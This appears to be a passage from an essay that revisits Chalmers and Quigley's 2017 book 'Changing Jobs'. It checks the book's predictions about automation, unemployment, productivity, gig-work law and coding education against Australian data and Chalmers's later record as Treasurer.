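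The clearest sign of trouble for exposed workers so far is in unemployment. In the decade before COVID, the unemployment rate of people from the most exposed occupations averaged 1.7 percentage points below that of people from the least exposed. The gap had shrunk to 1.2 points by November 2022 and to 0.2 by November 2025. It was already narrowing before ChatGPT, so AI can explain at most part of the change. The narrowing is also unwelcome, because it comes mainly from office workers becoming less secure.

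DEWR's study doesn't cover pay, so it can't show whether AI has shifted bargaining power. Treasury argues that AI supports wages and labour's share of income where it helps people produce more. But AI could make a worker more productive and easier to replace at the same time, and we can't tell from employment figures which effect on pay is stronger.

### Gains that have barely arrived

When Chalmers and Quigley rejected technological trickle-down, they assumed that the machines would produce large gains and asked who would get them. But Australian labour productivity has been mostly flat over the past decade, and it fell in 2024–25. In May 2026 the bank NAB (2026) saw little sign of a broad improvement in productivity from AI. The period since 2017 is a poor test of trickle-down because there has been so little to share, but it does show that new technology can spread widely without making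 the country much more productive.

Treasury assumes that productivity will eventually grow by 1.2 per cent a year. In Grattan's account, AI provides only part of this growth. Growth could reach 1.5 to 2 per cent if AI develops and spreads quickly, or stay at 0.5 to 0.8 per cent if it doesn't. Some coverage, such as Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026), made it sound as though AI would supply the full 1.2 per cent by 2030.

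Over 40 years, productivity growth of 0.5 per cent a year raises output per hour of work by 22 per cent. Growth of 1.2 per cent raises it by 61 per cent, and growth of 2 per cent raises it by 121 per cent. Chalmers and Quigley's question about how to share the gains matters far more at 2 per cent growth than at 0.5 per cent.

The Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a "defining influence" on the next 40 years, yet it projects that the economy will grow by 2 per cent a year, down from 3 per cent over the past 40. Bill Browne points out this mismatch in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) and argues that the official productivity estimates would do little more than maintain the status quo. AI could still play an important role while growth slows, since the population is ageing and growing more slowly.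 But Browne is right that the government is not forecasting a transformed economy. If the official numbers are correct, AI will mostly keep Australia from stagnating, and the book's more dramatic language about a new machine age will seem exaggerated.

### Seventeen employers

Chalmers predicted that a worker would have 17 employers and five careers, and used this to argue for income smoothing. The number of employers looks too high. In February 2026, 4.2 per cent of workers had started with their employer in the previous three months. At that rate, about 17 per cent start with a new employer each year, which comes to seven or eight employers over a 45-year working life.

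The pre-COVID average of 5.1 per cent gives about nine, and even 6 per cent, close to the peak before 2010, gives only 11. To reach 17, more than 9 per cent of workers would have to start with a new employer every quarter.

This is a rough calculation. It misses some jobs that last less than three months, and students and casual workers can have several of those before they start a career. But it also assumes 45 years of unbroken work, which many people don't have. The trend is also awkward for Chalmers, because Australians have been changing employers less even as politicians told them to expect constant change. DEWR reports that the hiring rate has been falling over the long term, and that the recent drop seems to be due to people moving directly from one job to another less often.

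That weakens the prediction more than it weakens the case for the policies. A worker who loses one good job at 50 may need income smoothing more than a young person who has left ten by choice. The number of careers is harder to check because it isn't obvious when a new job counts as a new career.

### Translators and driverless vehicles

Chalmers and Quigley feared that translators would lose income, which a count of jobs can miss. A translator who now corrects a machine's output for half the old fee still counts as employed in the labour force survey. The same is true in any occupation where AI lowers the price of the work before it replaces the worker. DEWR's finding of little job loss is therefore compatible with the book's account of translators, but doesn't confirm it.

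Chalmers quoted dates for driverless cars that ranged from 2020 to 2075, so almost any outcome would match one of them. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. The 2020 date is defensible if a service in one city is enough, but not if driverless cars have to replace ordinary ones. In Australia, truck driving was still one of the largest occupations in the least exposed fifth in February 2026, but the exposure scores cover only generative AI, so a low score doesn't show that truck drivers' jobs are safe from self-driving trucks.

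## What became of the book's ideas when Chalmers was Treasurer?

Chalmers became Treasurer when Labor won office in May 2022. The proposals he had called almost ready in 2017 have since become law or policy in some form, while the more unusual ones have mostly not been developed beyond outlines. This doesn't show that the book had much influence. The first proposals were almost ready because Labor and the unions were already working on them, and other ministers were responsible for most of the resulting laws.

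The clearest link between the book and the government is the economist Andrew Charlton. The idea for the book arose in a circle that he and Chalmers ran. In his lecture, Chalmers cited an estimate by Charlton's firm that automation could add $2.2 trillion to the Australian economy by 2030. Charlton is now the assistant minister for the digital economy, and his colleagues see him as something of an ambassador for AI, according to Grattan (2026) in *AI’s opportunities and risks front and centre on Albanese government’s agenda*.

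### The proposals in law

Labor adopted minimum standards for gig workers. The Fair Work Legislation Amendment (Closing Loopholes No. 2) Act 2024 lets the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, set standards for "employee-like" platform workers, such as those who have little bargaining power or earn less than an employee would for similar work. The standards can cover pay and insurance, but they can't set overtime rates or turn the workers into employees. Labor had promised this power in 2021, after a long union campaign.

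Portable entitlements have made less progress. Labor also promised in 2021 to develop them with the states, but by the end of 2025 it had created nothing like the central account that Chalmers described. Some states run narrower schemes, such as Victoria's, which began in 2019 and lets cleaners, security guards and community workers carry long service leave between employers. The previous, conservative government legislated to remove the $450 monthly threshold for superannuation, so a worker with three $400-a-month jobs now gets contributions of about $144 a month. But the change doesn't help most gig workers, because they aren't legally employees.

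Needs-based school funding was Labor policy well before the book, and the government is phasing it in slowly. A national standard sets how much each school should receive, including extra money for disadvantaged students. Under a 2024 law and agreements with every state and territory, the federal share for most public schools will rise from 20 to 25 per cent of that standard, and the states are to pay the rest. If the standard for a school is $10 million and its state already pays 75 per cent, the school will eventually get an extra $500,000 a year. Some schools won't reach the full amount until 2034.

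The government has done part of what the book proposed on training. It has paid for free courses at public vocational colleges since 2023, and a 2025 law commits it to supporting at least 100,000 free places a year from 2027. These help people who can set aside time to study. Singapore's SkillsFuture, which Chalmers took as his model, was meant to make learning a regular part of a job, which is harder to achieve with free courses.

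The closest official follow-up to *Changing Jobs* is *Working Future*, the employment white paper Chalmers released on 25 September 2023, six years to the day after the book came out. It names digital technology as one of five forces reshaping the economy and calls for people to keep learning throughout their careers. It also announces work on a National Skills Passport, a portable record of a person's qualifications.

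The white paper did much less about income smoothing. It doubled the time people can stay in the benefit system after they start earning too much to be paid, from 12 weeks to 24. A person whose new job ends after 20 weeks can go back on benefits without a new claim. That is useful, but it replaces none of the wages a displaced worker has lost. Labor also raised the main unemployment benefit by $40 a fortnight in 2023. By the end of 2025, it had not introduced wage insurance or anything similar.

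The government has therefore done more to prepare people for new jobs and regulate bad ones than to support the incomes of people who lose good ones. That fits the "no regrets" approach Chalmers described in 2017. But wage insurance would cost little if few people lost good jobs, so uncertainty about AI is a weak reason for leaving it out.

### Chalmers looks back

Chalmers returned to the book in a Guardian article, *Australia shouldn’t fear the AI revolution* (August 2025). He wrote that leafing through it showed how breathtaking the pace of change had been since. The article kept the three paths from the preface. Chalmers rejected both letting technology rip and turning back the clock, and wanted a "responsible middle course" that would make Australians "beneficiaries not victims" of the change.

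He was much more optimistic, though. In 2017 he had warned that Australia was "dangerously ill-prepared", and he had made hollowing out central to his account of inequality. By 2025 he was describing it as something that "some economists have suggested". He thought many middle-skilled workers might use AI to take on more specialised and better-paid work, and that the middle had "the most to gain and the most at stake".

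His main evidence was a study which found that more than half of the uses of language models involved augmentation, in which a worker goes back and forth with the machine. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study describes people who still have the work, and augmentation can itself reduce the number of workers. If AI lets ten people do what twelve did before, all ten are augmented and the employer may no longer need the other two.

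Chalmers's use of translation shows how far his emphasis had moved. In 2017 translators were his favourite example of skilled people who might lose their income. In 2025 he praised eBay's translation tools, which had increased trade across borders as much as bringing buyers and sellers 26 per cent closer together would. He didn't mention translators. Cheap translation is good for exporters and bad for people who translate for a living, but the book's point was that governments should look after the translators too.

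The article also covers dangers he said little about in his 2017 interviews about jobs. AI can spread disinformation, help fraudsters and make surveillance cheaper, including at work. Algorithms can be biased, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible for their decisions. Chalmers also noted that American developers had built about 70 per cent of the widely used foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Three American firms had 65 per cent of the world's cloud computing market. This complicates his old warning about the owners of the robots, because an Australian government has less power over owners abroad.

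He nevertheless proposed to regulate "as much as necessary" to protect people and "as little as possible" to encourage innovation. This isn't quite a retreat from the book, because most of the proposals he promoted in 2017 concerned schools, workplace law and benefits, and a government can intervene heavily in those while regulating the technology fairly lightly. But the lighter the rules on AI, the more workers depend on the other protections. The article's five next steps included training, data centres and better public services, but not portable entitlements or income smoothing.

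A month later, another minister in Chalmers's portfolio gave a speech closer in spirit to the book, which Treasury published as *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025). The minister wanted workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI, and called training "a right, not a privilege". The speech is hopeful too, and cites an estimate that 87 per cent of jobs are more exposed to augmentation than to automation. I wouldn't call a job safe if it scores 0.7 for augmentation and 0.6 for automation, but it counts towards the 87 per cent because the estimate only compares the two scores.

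### Questions from two old interviewers

In a speech on AI in July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to legislate standards for large data centres and to give artists and writers control over the use of their work in AI training. He also put a new office in charge of coordinating ministers. Two broadcasters who had interviewed Chalmers about the book in 2017 then questioned him again.

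In Treasury's *Interview with Steve Austin, Brisbane Mornings, ABC Radio* (2026), Austin asked Chalmers whether AI would reduce the number of federal public servants. Chalmers first said that the numbers were about right and that the nature of the work would change. When Austin pressed him, he answered, "No, I don't anticipate that." He explained that the public service had taken on new work, such as disability insurance and more veterans' claims.

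This is consistent with the book's view that AI will change jobs more than it removes them, but it hardly tests that view, because the government decides how many people it employs. If 100 staff process 1,000 claims a week and AI makes them 20 per cent faster, the government can process 1,200 claims with the same staff, or the original 1,000 with about 83. Chalmers has chosen something like the first option, which would shorten veterans' waits but save nothing on wages.

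In Treasury's *Interview with Alan Kohler, That's Business, ABC podcast* (2026), Kohler suggests that Chalmers's approach to AI has been "fairly laissez-faire", which is close to the let-it-rip path the book rejects. Chalmers disagrees, and points to a national AI plan, an earlier version of the data-centre standards and a new AI Safety Institute.

Kohler then asked what the real risks were. Chalmers mentioned anxiety among workers. When Kohler said he meant actual risks, Chalmers said the big one was that AI might fail to improve people's working lives. He didn't say that some might lose their jobs. He spent longer on the energy, water and land that data centres use. Kohler also asked twice whether developers would have to test models before release, as drug companies do, and Chalmers said only that the models of regulation were still evolving. When Kohler raised a public statement that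 treats the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, Chalmers accepted that the stakes were high and said the government intended to get it right.

Some of this vagueness may reflect a divided ministry. Grattan describes a tug-of-war between enthusiasts and more cautious ministers. Ed Husic, a former industry minister, had favoured a single new law on AI, but the government chose to leave the subject to individual ministers and regulators. That approach may suit workplace law, which already has a tribunal, but it is less suited to issues like pre-release testing, which don't belong to any one portfolio.

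### A budget that leans on AI

By September 2026 Chalmers was calling AI the biggest economic transformation "in our lifetime". He opened *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (The Australian Financial Review, 2026) with the Industrial Revolution, when a textile worker went from spinning one thread at a time to 400 and British cotton output rose tenfold in 40 years. The book's account of the same period told the story of Elizabeth Bentley, the child worker. The article calls for broad-based benefits and acknowledges serious risks, but its account of the Industrial Revolution covers only output.

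Chalmers also wrote that Australia was "better placed, better prepared" than most other countries. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2017 warning, since a country can be ahead of the others and still be ill-prepared. In his foreword to the Australian Treasury's 2026 intergenerational report, he supports the claim by citing universal health care, superannuation, clean energy and strong institutions. Health care that doesn't depend on an employer protects people who lose their jobs, but Australia already had universal health care and superannuation when he gave the warning.

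The report, released on 21 September, begins with a 30-page chapter on the "AI revolution". The previous report, in 2023, forecast that AI and robotics would do very little for productivity over 40 years, according to *Tech alone won't boost Australia's productivity*, an article from ACS, the professional body for technology workers. Yet the official assumption about productivity growth is still 1.2 per cent a year, as it was in 2023, and the new report presents AI mainly as a reason to believe that figure.

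Critics doubt even that number. Tarric Brooker calls it overly optimistic in MacroBusiness' *Labor glosses over productivity recession* (2026). Recent figures support him. In *Productivity update*, a Productivity Commission note, Robson (2026) reports that output rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to June while hours worked rose by 2.3 per cent, so output per hour fell. One year is a poor guide to the next forty, but the forecast will come true only if AI turns this decline around. Greg Jericho goes further in The Point's *The Intergenerational Report has found its shiny new toy*, calling the interest in AI and data centres "fad-like".

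The report projects that GDP per person will rise from $99,200 to $157,300 by 2065–66, in today's dollars. If productivity grew by 0.8 per cent a year instead of the assumed 1.2, and nothing else changed, the final figure would be about $134,000. Chalmers seems aware of this risk. ACS quotes him as saying that "we can't just sit around and hope" for AI's benefits. He was urging firms to adopt AI. The remark resembles the book's case against technological trickle-down, but the book was about who would share in the gains.

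In *2065*, the finance commentator Peter Switzer (2026) makes the objection most relevant to the book. He argues that the forecast that helps the budget may come at the expense of the workers Chalmers claims to champion. If firms become more productive by employing fewer people, output per hour rises and the forecast looks good, whatever happens to the people who have left.

But the budget would probably suffer too, because it relies heavily on income tax. As Austin reminded Chalmers, the Parliamentary Budget Office expects personal income tax to drive revenue growth over the next decade, as rising wages push people into higher tax brackets. If AI held wages down and sent the profits to foreign owners, the government would miss out on much of that revenue. So Chalmers has a fiscal as well as a moral reason to want the gains to reach workers. His general answer, quoted in an earlier report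 on Switzer's site, is that Australia can "maximise the economic upside and minimise the risks". He repeats the book's aim there without saying which policy would achieve it.

More recently, Chalmers has focused on the ordinary economy. According to New England Times' *'Serious moment'* (23 November 2026), Australia will probably avoid a recession, but Chalmers warned that high unemployment and inflation would last well into 2027. Income smoothing would be most useful in a slowdown, and a worker who loses a third of their income needs help whether the cause is AI or a rise in interest rates.

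### Should children still learn to code?

Chalmers and Quigley wanted every child to learn programming. This was less radical than it sounds, because education ministers had already endorsed a national digital technologies curriculum in 2015, with some programming for all children up to Year 8. The book presented programming as a skill that would protect people against machines, but AI now writes a great deal of software.

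AI hasn't yet ruined the job market for programmers, whose numbers grew by a quarter between ChatGPT's release and February 2026. Firms may want more software as it gets cheaper to write. But the growth figure covers everyone in the occupation, and a child who was ten when the book came out is only nineteen now. Total employment can keep growing for a while even if firms hire fewer beginners. ACS reports that Treasury is watching entry-level workers overseas for early signs of this.

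The government has also made its own progress harder to judge. It had a goal of 1.2 million people in technology jobs by 2030, but the industry department has "ceased" measuring it, according to ACS. Families deciding whether a computing degree is worthwhile now have one fewer official figure to go by, though this doesn't mean that demand has fallen or that the government has formally given up the goal.

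The case for computational thinking is stronger than the case for coding as job training. Chalmers proposed a portable account, for example, to which each platform contributes in proportion to the work it uses. An AI model could write the program in minutes, but somebody has to decide how to treat an hour that a driver spends waiting with two apps open. That hour could count for both platforms, be split between them or not count at all. The program will run under any of these rules, so a person who has never learned to break a problem into cases may not notice that there is a choice to make.

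Writing some code is probably the best way for children to learn to specify a task and check the result, just as people learn arithmetic by doing sums that a calculator could do. So the book's advice still makes sense for schools if that is the aim. It is much less convincing as a promise that coding will lead to a secure job.

The same distinction applies to mathematics. The decline that worried Chalmers had not reversed by 2020, when the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute found that fewer than 10 per cent of Year 12 students were taking the most advanced courses. Australia needs some of those students as engineers and researchers. But the maths most people need to check a machine's work is more basic, such as telling a fall in percentage points from a fall in per cent. Getting more teenagers into advanced calculus would do little for the one in five who, according to Chalmers, take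 no maths at all.
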